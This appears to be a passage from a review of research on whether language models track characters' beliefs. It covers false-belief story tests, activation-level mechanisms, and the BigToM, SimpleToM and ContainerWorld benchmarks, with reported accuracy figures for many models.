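Outsiders can find out much more about an *open-weight* model because its developers publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can run the model, read the probability it gives to each possible next word and examine its internal activations. For a few families, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, the developers publish the training text too. Many open models also come in a base version, so researchers can see what training on next-word prediction alone produces.

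### Sean's book

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote 12 new unexpected-transfer stories. In one, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in and moves the book to the basket. In the false-belief version, Sean is in the kitchen when she moves it. In the true-belief version, he watches her and then goes to the kitchen. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read more.

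The last sentence stops just before the location, reading either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". For both endings, the right word is "box" if Sean was away and "basket" if he watched. The stories also vary which location is mentioned first and which last, and each location appears exactly twice before the final sentence. That makes 16 versions of each story and 192 in all. A model that always repeats the last-mentioned location would score 50%, as would one that always gives the object's real location.

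"Sean thinks" asks for a belief, but "Sean goes to get" asks for an action, which makes it a simple test of forward prediction.

The researchers give the model the unfinished story, read the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as the next word, and take the logarithm of their ratio. If "box" has a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A positive number means the model favours the old location, and a negative number means it favours the new one. The model is correct if the number is positive when Sean was away and negative when he watched. The size of the number also matters, because a model may favour the same location in both versions but less strongly in one. Trott and colleagues call a model *sensitive* to the character's knowledge if its numbers differ reliably between the two versions.

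OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, chose the right location 74.5% of the time. People chose it 82.7% of the time, excluding nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly for wrong answers about where the object was at the start or the end. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Most of the wrong answers about where the object was named neither location, which suggests that those people weren't reading. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers, though a few of the people excluded may have found the story confusing.

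### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 open-weight models from five families: Pythia (2023), Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 (all 2024), and OLMo 2 (2024–25). Fourteen of them were sensitive to what the character had seen, and all 14 shifted in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not much above guessing. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, which reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in 2022. (The "13B" means 13 billion parameters, another word for weights.)

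A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference after controlling for model size. The result of 14 out of 41 therefore depends heavily on how many small models were in the sample. The team also ran seven larger models remotely, including Llama 3 70B. All were sensitive, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%.

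People named the old location more often when the character had been away than when the character had watched the move, and this difference was considerably larger for people than for any of the 41 models. Every model's probabilities predicted people's answers better when combined with whether the character had seen the move, so people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that the probabilities did not capture. At best, a model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across stories.

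These results cover only the models in the sample and don't set a limit on what models can learn from text. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't check how developers trained them. There seem to be no published results on these stories for the leading models of 2026.

### What the word "thinks" does

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models had higher overall accuracy because they did better on false-belief stories, but they did worse on true-belief stories.

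The table gives the reported accuracies for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training. Each accuracy is based on 48 stories. The last two rows, calculated from those accuracies, show how many percentage points more often the model named the old location when the character had been away than when the character had watched.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
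| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Effect of having been away, "goes to get" | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |
| Effect of having been away, "thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |

In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, the 13B model scored 94% on false-belief stories with "thinks", but the true-belief controls show that it named the old location almost regardless of what the character had seen. Without those controls, its score would have looked like mastery. The 7B model did the opposite with "goes to get", naming the object's real location in all but 2 of 96 stories.

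The last two rows separate these habits from the response to the character's knowledge. With "goes to get", that response grows from almost nothing in the two smaller models to 58 points in the largest. So the fall in true-belief accuracy from 100% to 75% doesn't mean that the larger models understand less. The 7B model got its perfect score by always naming the real location, while the 32B model often names the old one, usually when that is the right answer. The 32B model averages 79% over the two "goes to get" rows, close to the human 82.7% for both endings together. The two larger models make better use of what the character saw on the action question than on the other question. GPT-3 showed the same pattern in 2022.

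OLMo 2 32B is ahead of the 13B version overall in these figures, while Trott and colleagues found the 13B version ahead in 2026. The two teams calculated word probabilities in slightly different ways, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table is for a checkpoint from before the later stages of training. Either could explain the disagreement, which is a reason not to conclude much from a difference between two models.

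Across all 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues report an interaction of 2.07 in log-odds between the wording and whether the belief is true. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The interaction means that changing "thinks" to "goes to get" shifts the log-odds on true-belief stories by 2.07 more than on false-belief stories. The odds of a correct answer therefore change by a factor of about eight (e^2.07) in true-belief stories relative to false-belief stories. For example, a model's accuracy might fall from 50% to 25% on false-belief stories, which cuts the odds to a third, and rise from 50% to 73% on true-belief stories, which multiplies them by about 2.7.

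They explain it by how people use the verb. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store, and that Alex is aware of it, will normally say that Alex *knows* Bo went. Saying that Alex *thinks* so suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Alex is wrong. Linguists call this hint an *anti-presupposition*. If people mostly write "thinks" where a belief is doubtful or false, a next-word predictor will learn to expect a mistaken belief after the word.

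In 2026 Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found that readers, like the models, named the old location more often after "thinks". The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, so the bias alone isn't a sign that a model lacks something people have. But people are much more responsive than the models to what the character saw, and that word rarely overrides it.

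"Goes to get" may have a bias of its own, toward the book's real location, because in most stories a person who goes to get a book from a basket finds it there. That would fit the 7B model's answers. Neither ending would then be a neutral test, so a fair score needs both endings and both kinds of story.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy slightly and recovered part of the loss on false-belief stories that end in "goes to get". Reasoning training raised accuracy more, but mainly on false-belief stories with "thinks". It also lowered true-belief performance and increased the penalty for "goes to get" in false-belief stories by 1.09 in log-odds.

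The pattern resembles that of o3-mini, whose true-belief accuracy fell as its reasoning effort rose. But the evidence here is weaker than it looks, because only two of the families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning versions. The test also uses the probability of the next word after the story, so reasoning models can't write out the steps they normally would before answering. It therefore shows how reasoning training affects a model's immediate guess, which may differ from the answer the model would reach after working through the story.

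### When the bias appears in training

The OLMo developers published checkpoints, which are copies of their models saved throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability develops. OLMo 2 7B scored above 80% on a benchmark of English grammar within its first 25 billion tokens. It took at least 300 billion tokens to score consistently above chance on the belief stories, according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues. The opposite effects of "thinks" on true-belief and false-belief stories also developed during pre-training, so post-training didn't create them.

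In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) ran the same stories on checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, with about a tenth as much training text as OLMo 2 or less. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, despite its larger training set, so the ability needed both a large network and a lot of text. In the 13B model, accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped suddenly late in pre-training, just as accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes to get" rose. Both changes would be expected if the model had become more likely to name the old location in general.

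Rivière and colleagues then asked about the other character. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta knows where the wine is because she moved it. But when the story ended with a sentence about where Marta thinks the wine is, OLMo 2 13B gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. The error was worse in stories where David had been away, though his absence doesn't change what Marta knows. The model correctly identified where the wine was at the start and end, and that Marta had moved it to the fridge, but when asked who had put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

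A reader who worked out each character's belief from who was present would not make these errors. The model seems to have learned separate things about such stories, for example where the object is and that somebody is usually mistaken, but it doesn't reliably connect the mistake to the right person. Ullman's question about Mark and the cat exposed the same weakness in GPT-3.5. Judging by Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table, the 32B model might do better, but Rivière and colleagues concentrated on the 13B model.

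### Had the models seen the stories?

If the models saw these stories in training, all of these scores could be meaningless. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked for this in the published training data of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2. They first excluded sources unlikely to contain the stories, such as computer code, mathematics and academic papers. Much of the remaining data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its index had seven entries for the pages where Trott and colleagues had posted their materials, but the saved copies did not include the stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also searched the post-training examples, about 437,000 for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, and found no exact copies.

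The search makes it unlikely that the models memorised the 192 stories wholesale. But it would miss close paraphrases and copies posted elsewhere, and Trott and colleagues had printed the story about Sean in full in an academic paper. It also can't rule out that the models learned from similar stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept that the format is very close to the classic Sally-Anne test, and suggest that models may have picked up stereotyped responses from such texts. They say that settling this would require training a model on text without any of the classic stories.

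### Adding and removing "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce the effect of the wording by changing a model's activations. They gave OLMo 2 7B Instruct pairs of stories that differed only in their endings. Much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues had done for character traits, they subtracted the activations at the last word of the "goes to get" versions from those of the "thinks" versions, and called the average difference a *think vector*. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model processed another story. For each of the 12 scenarios, they calculated the vector from the other 11, so that it couldn't carry information about the story being tested.

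The vector had its strongest effects in layers 10 to 12. Adding it to false-belief stories ending in "goes to get" raised accuracy, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. In true-belief stories with the same ending, the effects were reversed. So the vector mostly moved the answer towards the old location, whatever the character had seen. The exception was false-belief stories that already ended in "thinks", where adding the vector lowered accuracy, perhaps because accuracy was already near the maximum and it only disrupted the model.

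This is good evidence that the bias has an internal cause separate from any record of who saw what. It's less clear that the cause is the word "thinks", because the two endings also differ in whether they describe an action and whether they use "from the" or "in the", and the vector includes all of these differences.

### How a model looks up what Bob believes

The studies so far infer what a model does from its answers and from the effects of changing its activations. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. A transformer processes text in layers. Each word has a list of numbers that every layer updates, and a mechanism called attention lets a word's numbers draw on those of earlier words.

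In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Llama gets to "beer" in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the numbers at "Bob" and "bottle" include tags for their order of appearance, which are *first character* and *first object*. Carla and the cup get the tags for second.
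2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of Bob's and the bottle's tags are present at the word "beer", along with beer's own tag, *first drink*. The three are now stored together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and by layer 34 their tags have also reached the last word of the prompt. Attention matches them to the same pair of tags at "beer" and brings back the tag *first drink*, but not yet the word.
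4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the tag *first drink* to look back at the story once more, and retrieves "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. Lookbacks make sense for a program that processes a story before it gets the question. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can label the facts so that they are easy to find later.

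Their best evidence for the tags comes from copying the model's activations from one story into another. In the first story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story had new drinks and the characters in reverse order, so the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the activations at the last word of the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but the right answer to neither. After layer 56, the same copying made it answer "tea". So the model was carrying the drink's position in the middle layers, and the drink itself only later. It is hard to see how word associations alone could produce "beer".

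The model uses another lookback to account for what a character saw. Its instructions are to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container, so "unknown" is the correct answer to what Bob believes the *cup* contains. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer becomes "coffee". The model gives the sentence about observing its own tag, and between layers 24 and 31 it uses that tag at the words of the question to retrieve information about Carla. This information is probably her order tag, which would let the model find what Carla did when answering a question about Bob, but the stories had only two characters, which wasn't enough to be sure.

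Prakash and colleagues found similar steps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The method works for any names and drinks, so the models are probably not recalling a text or a familiar script. The task is easy, though, because the prompt spells out the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe, and the stories say outright who can see whom. The experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what goes wrong in the others. Bob also never has a false belief about the cup; he just doesn't know what is in it.

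### One mechanism for beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied stories about characters who are mistaken. For example, Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red, and the model must answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's real colour. They tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2, and found two separate parts. One stores a colour and works the same way whether the colour is believed or real. The other, which they call a *router*, acts at the end of the question and selects which of the two colours the model gives.

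To test the router, the researchers copied its activity from a sentence about a different object in a different colour. When that sentence was about a belief, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, rather than to the colour in the other sentence. When they removed the router's activity from OLMo 2 7B, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

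The model can also infer the stored belief from what a character saw. In another story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol had seen, Qwen2.5-7B's answer about Carol's belief changed in 99% of cases. When the text stated what a character believed, adding a sentence about what the character saw made no difference. Models with 3 billion parameters failed the Carol stories or answered them unreliably, which fits the effect of model size on Trott and colleagues' stories.

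In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same team then tested whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs. They gave three models of about 3 billion parameters sentences in which a flower has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in a film, yesterday or in a hypothetical situation. A router trained on one of these contexts largely controlled the others, and belief was not a special case. The mechanism seems to keep different versions of a fact apart, including a character's belief about it.

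Predicting behaviour takes more than that, because people act on their beliefs but not on the colour of a flower in a painting. If Anna thinks the cup is blue, she will look for a blue cup. Steele and colleagues say that their stories don't test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. They also found that when a question mentions neither belief nor reality, as in "The cup is", the models usually give the real colour. "Sean goes to get the book from the" doesn't mention a belief either. If the router depends on a cue such as "thinks", a model may give the real location when it predicts what Sean will do, as OLMo 2 7B nearly always did. OLMo 2 32B usually named the box when Sean had been away, so it must have some way of using his belief without the cue. Researchers could look for it by repeating the router experiments on the "goes to get" endings, but none seem to have done so yet.

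## Everyday stories: knowing what a character is unaware of and predicting what they do

In the stories about Sean's book and John's cat, an object moves while its owner is out of the room. People can be unaware of things for many other reasons. For example, a shopper can't see into a sealed packet, and a patient may never hear about a drug's side effects. BigToM (2023) and SimpleToM (2024) contain short stories about everyday ignorance, with separate questions about what a character knows and what the character will do.

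### Noor's oat milk

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built the BigToM benchmark from a causal template in which what a person perceives leads to a belief, and the belief combines with a desire to produce an action. They had GPT-4 write one sentence for each part of 200 stories, and assembled the sentences into 25 versions of each story, which gave 5,000 test items.

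In one story, Noor works in a coffee shop and wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces it with almond milk.

In the easiest test, the model has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. The story ends by stating whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to say what she believes is in the pitcher. The correct answer is almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't.

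The next test uses the same story but moves from what Noor perceives to what she will do. She will go back to the fridge for oat milk if she saw the swap, and otherwise make the latte with whatever is in the pitcher. The model has to infer her belief and combine it with what she wants. This is forward prediction with the formula for Mara, except that the story states the goal and the sum runs over possible beliefs.

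The hardest test is an inverse inference, from action to belief. The story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap and ends with what she did. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she probably believes it is oat milk, but if she goes back to the fridge, she probably knows about the swap.

The table gives the scores of GPT-4 (March 2023) when the story also stated Noor's original belief and the prompt contained no worked example. A story counts as correct in the last column only if the model got both versions right.

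| Test | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to belief | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Perception to action | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Action to belief | 62% | 77% | 40% |

GPT-4 matched people at predicting actions and came close to them at inferring beliefs from what Noor saw. Gandhi and colleagues recruited only 20 people for the comparison. When people had to infer a character's belief from an action, they scored 82% if the character had seen the change and 72% if the character had missed it. Gandhi and colleagues think people found this hard because they couldn't be sure whether the character had found out about the change. For example, a hurried barista might know about the almond milk and use it anyway.

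On the hardest test, leaving out the sentence about Noor's original belief made GPT-4 name that belief less often, but didn't change how well it used Noor's action to tell whether the belief was the right answer. Its score fell from 77% to 53% on stories where the original belief was right and rose from 62% to 86% on stories where it was wrong. GPT-4 therefore named the original belief 39 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, both with the sentence (77% against 38%) and without it (53% against 14%). For people, the difference was 54 points.

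Some of the items are faulty. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the stories contained errors of common sense. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found enough incoherent stories and wrong answers to have 510 people re-annotate a sample of 600. Only 249 reached more than 90% agreement. Some of the other 351 may just be hard rather than faulty, but the result suggests that 3% was too low. GPT-4o (2024) scored 98% on the 249.

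That score shows that GPT-4o can predict an action from a belief when the story makes the belief obvious, as BigToM's stories do by stating that Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap. A model could learn to match "does not see" with the action a character would take if nothing had changed, without working out what anyone knows.

### Mary's Pringles

The 1,147 stories in *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) leave out these cues. Each story has two sentences. One gives a fact that the character has no way of knowing, and the other describes what the character is doing. No word such as "sees" or "thinks" reveals that the character is unaware of the fact, so the model has to infer this from how the world works.

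The stories cover ten kinds of hidden information. Some are about things people buy, such as food with a hidden fault, second-hand goods, products with misleading labels, and remedies whose sellers keep quiet about the drawbacks. Others involve the contents of people's own bags or of reused packaging, such as a KFC bag with yogurt in it. The rest deal with a business's behind-the-scenes practices, misconduct nobody witnessed, features of the body under clothing, and locked devices or accounts.

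In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow, each with two possible answers:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because the can is sealed and opaque.
2. What will she probably do next, pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay.
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

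Mary's goal, to get chips she can eat, is the same whichever action the model predicts. She would report the mould if she knew about it. SimpleToM therefore tests whether a model uses a character's belief to predict an action, and it hardly tests goal inference.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,600 stories, each about a character who is unaware of some fact. Each story came with one action the character would take while unaware and another they would take after somehow learning the fact. Three annotators judged whether the fact was out of the ordinary and whether the character was unlikely to notice it. They also judged whether each action was likely in the case it was written for and unlikely in the other. Gu and colleagues dropped a story if any annotator answered "no" to any question, which removed about two thirds of them. The annotators had passed a qualifying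 test that 81 of 100 candidates failed.

They tested 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will they do next? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
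| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All 21 models were better at judging what a character is aware of than at predicting what the character does next. Newer models in the table are not consistently better at predicting actions. OpenAI's full o1, released three months after o1-preview, scored only 58.8% on the next action, or 60.2% with high reasoning effort.

### Why a score can be worse than guessing

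A model that guessed between the two answers on all 1,147 questions would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% on the last question can't come from guessing. The model can tell the two answers apart, but it usually chooses the wrong one. GPT-3.5 (November 2023) did the same when predicting actions, scoring 7.6%.

Models would get these scores if they made the simple mistake of assuming that the character knows what the reader knows. A reader who forgets that Mary can't see the mould will expect her to report it and will think it unreasonable of her to pay. The errors can't come from following an ordinary shopping script, because people at a checkout usually pay. A model that ignored the mould completely would get nearly all the questions about actions right.

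GPT-4o made this mistake in its written reasoning when Gu and colleagues asked it to think step by step. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

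GPT-4o's 49.5% on actions is more likely to reflect a mixture of stories it gets right and stories it gets wrong than guessing. Models' scores on actions varied widely with the kind of hidden information and were highest for stories about remedies. In one of these, a sports therapist knows that a cream contains a banned substance but praises it to an athlete to earn commission. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert in stories about health. The story also practically tells the reader that the therapist is deceiving the athlete, which may help. Even in these stories, models tended to call the purchase unreasonable.

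### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues then tried several ways of closing the gap. In the most direct one, the prompt repeats the question about awareness and the model's own answer, then asks what the character will do. The table shows how this and other additions changed the percentage of actions that three 2024 models predicted correctly.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
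|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| System prompt: consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| System prompt: also consider what each person is aware of | 68.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Think step by step, including about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8 | 89.5 | 96.9 |

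A general prompt to think step by step helped two of the models somewhat but didn't help Llama. The reminder helped all three much more. GPT-4o already answered the awareness question correctly 95.6% of the time, so its problem was failing to use that answer when the question was about something else. Being able to give a piece of information when asked is evidently not enough for a model to use it in a prediction.

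The step-by-step instruction mentions awareness but doesn't name the relevant fact. Given this instruction, the models can mostly infer who is unaware of what, so their weakness seems to be in recognising that awareness matters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written some of the stories themselves, including the correct next action for a character who doesn't know the hidden fact.

This fits Steele and colleagues' finding that small models usually gave an object's real colour unless the question contained a cue such as "thinks". "What will Mary likely do next?" contains no such cue, but the reminder does. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o uses the same mechanism, though. People also sometimes fail to use what they know about someone else's view. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which people often made errors when they had to allow for objects that another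 person couldn't see. In other experiments, GPT-4o has shown a related inconsistency between predicting what an agent will do and inferring what lies behind its actions.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ask whether the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or have it but don't reliably apply it. They reran SimpleToM on three small open models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of actions these models predicted correctly.

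| Model | No addition | Think step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 32.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.7 | 46.6 | 62.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The reminder more than doubled Llama's score, which favours the hypothesis of unused ability. But Llama was still wrong in more than a third of the stories, even though the prompt included its answers about awareness, which were over 99% correct. Adding a small amount of training on one answered question raised its score only to 69.7%. Both hypotheses are probably partly true for models of this size, but unused ability is the better explanation for the large models, where most of the gap closes.

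That conclusion depends on whether the reminder improved the models' reasoning, and SimpleToM can't quite establish that it did. Its characters are always unaware of the hidden fact, so the correct answer about awareness is always "no" and the correct action is always the one an unaware person would take. A prompt that made models assume everyone is ignorant would raise their scores just as much. This is plausible, since o3-mini became more likely to attribute false beliefs to characters as its reasoning effort increased, whether or not the characters held them.

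Gu and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that when a character's belief is true, a model could predict the action correctly from the facts alone. That is right for a single story, but matched pairs can avoid this problem, which is why researchers such as Trott and colleagues use them. In a matched version of the Pringles story, Mary might open the can and look inside before she gets to the cashier, and then she should report the mould. If a reminder raised scores on both versions, that would be much better evidence that models can use what they infer about a character.

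Part of the reminder's effect may also come from the question rather than the answer. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses between listed options and gives a probability for each. Jev improved when it was given a related question about a character's mental state along with a predicted answer, and most of the improvement came from the question. Jev is a different kind of system from GPT-4o, but the result agrees with the idea that models mainly need a hint that awareness matters.

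### Does the mould have to matter?

A more charitable explanation of the wrong predictions is that the model predicts that someone in the story will discover the mould. Writers rarely mention mould in a can of chips unless it matters later, and a model trained to continue text may have learned this. It would then choose "report the mouldy chips" as the likelier next event, without having confused Mary's knowledge with its own. Hu and colleagues made a similar point about the labels in Ullman's edited stories.

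The annotators' agreement is only partial evidence against this. They agreed that Mary was unlikely to notice the mould, so nothing in the story itself leads to its discovery. But they read on the annotation form that the character was unaware of it, and then answered which action would fit an aware or an unaware person. They were therefore judging what follows from ignorance rather than predicting how the story would continue.

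In a smaller but more relevant check, Gu and colleagues asked people the same three questions about 50 of the stories, five of each kind. The participants remained accurate on all three, and their accuracy dropped much less between awareness and action than the models' did. They presumably knew that writers mention things for a reason, yet they still mostly expected the character to carry on unaware. The sample is small, with one answer per question, but if this convention caused so many of the models' errors, it should have misled people more than it did.

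The reminder's effect also counts against the charitable explanation that models treat the text as fiction. Characters in stories never know what they are about to discover, so telling a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould gives it no reason to stop expecting her to find it. Yet the reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9%. However, the reminder could also reveal what the quiz is about, which could lead a model to stop treating the text as fiction. Chung and colleagues' finding about related questions is compatible with this possibility.

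The wrong answers about reasonableness are harder to explain by an expectation that someone will find the mould. Mary has already paid by then, so the model has no future event to predict, and expecting a discovery gives no reason to call her unreasonable. Yet GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories. The word "unreasonable" might cause these errors, since people sometimes call a choice unreasonable because it turned out badly, and the annotators never checked this question. But Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, including asking whether it was wrong of the character to act that way, and three large models still scored no more than 30%. These results and GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake make it likely that most of the errors come from assuming that characters know what the reader knows. Some of the wrong predictions about actions may still come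 from expecting a discovery.

All 21 models were post-trained and were answering a question, which should weaken the influence of storytelling conventions. That influence could be stronger in a base model. One way to test this would be to have a base model continue each story with and without the hidden fact, and count how often the character discovers something wrong.

### Other formats and newer models

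The way a test collects answers makes a large difference to small models' scores. Gu and colleagues asked for the letter of the chosen answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. On the question of reasonableness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 23.4% with letters and 74.0% with probabilities, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore mean little. The gap between awareness and action is more robust, since both models show it with either method. Qwen scored higher on awareness than on action by 51 points with letters and 33 with probabilities, and Llama did so by 50 and 71 points.

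There is little evidence on models released in 2026. In October, Chung and colleagues published results on 891 SimpleToM questions, but gave only one overall score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. If a third of the questions were about awareness and GPT-5.6-Luna got nearly all of those right, it must have got only about a quarter of the others right. The gap between its scores on the awareness questions and the others would then be at least as wide as GPT-4o's.

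These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the questions and prompts were different. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' test and 55.2% in this one. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-5.6-Luna, which is a reason to be careful about what the overall score measures. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on BigToM, with 86.9% against 85.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, after Chung and colleagues dropped 50 items whose stories lacked an event that the answer depended on.

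Saxena and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, say it is an open question whether the gap persists in frontier models. There seem to be no published SimpleToM scores for the strongest models of 2026, or published tests of the reminder on them.

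## The same decision in two settings: ContainerWorld and MovieWorld

A reader who uses Mara's goal to predict her choice between nearby coffee and more distant tea should do equally well whether she is on a street or in an airport. Most tests can't check this, because their new stories change the decision along with the setting. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) presents a single decision as two different scenes and tests GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, on every version of both. Earlier work gave a reason to expect uneven results. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) notes that language models can fail a task after passing one with an identical structure, and pairs them with an inverse planning model for that reason.

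Muchovej and colleagues treat a theory of mind as a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They require this model to be *coherent*, meaning that it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It must also be *abstract*, so that it works the same way in unrelated settings, and *consistent*, so that the same model is used to predict actions and to infer mental states from them.

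The last two requirements don't refer to human answers. A model that expects people to seek out fruit they dislike would still be consistent if it inferred that someone who crosses a room for apples dislikes them.

### One prompt and its twin

In ContainerWorld, John stands in the corner of a large room. A closed box is within reach, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. John can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. Combining the 9 pairs of beliefs, 3 sets of likes and dislikes and 9 pairs of true contents gives 243 prompts.

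In one ContainerWorld example, John wants a piece of fruit. He likes apples and dislikes oranges. He believes the apples are in the basket and the oranges are in the box, but they are actually the other way around. John will go to the basket because he acts on what he believes. A model that relied on the true contents would answer "box".

In MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival and speaks too little of the language to ask around. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both last 120 minutes, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. In the prompt that corresponds to John's, Alex likes action and dislikes romance. He believes that the early film is a romance and the late one an action film, but the reverse is true. The matching answer is that he will wait for the late film. The 90-minute wait replaces the 50-step walk in ContainerWorld.

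### Why "always the box" is right 85% of the time

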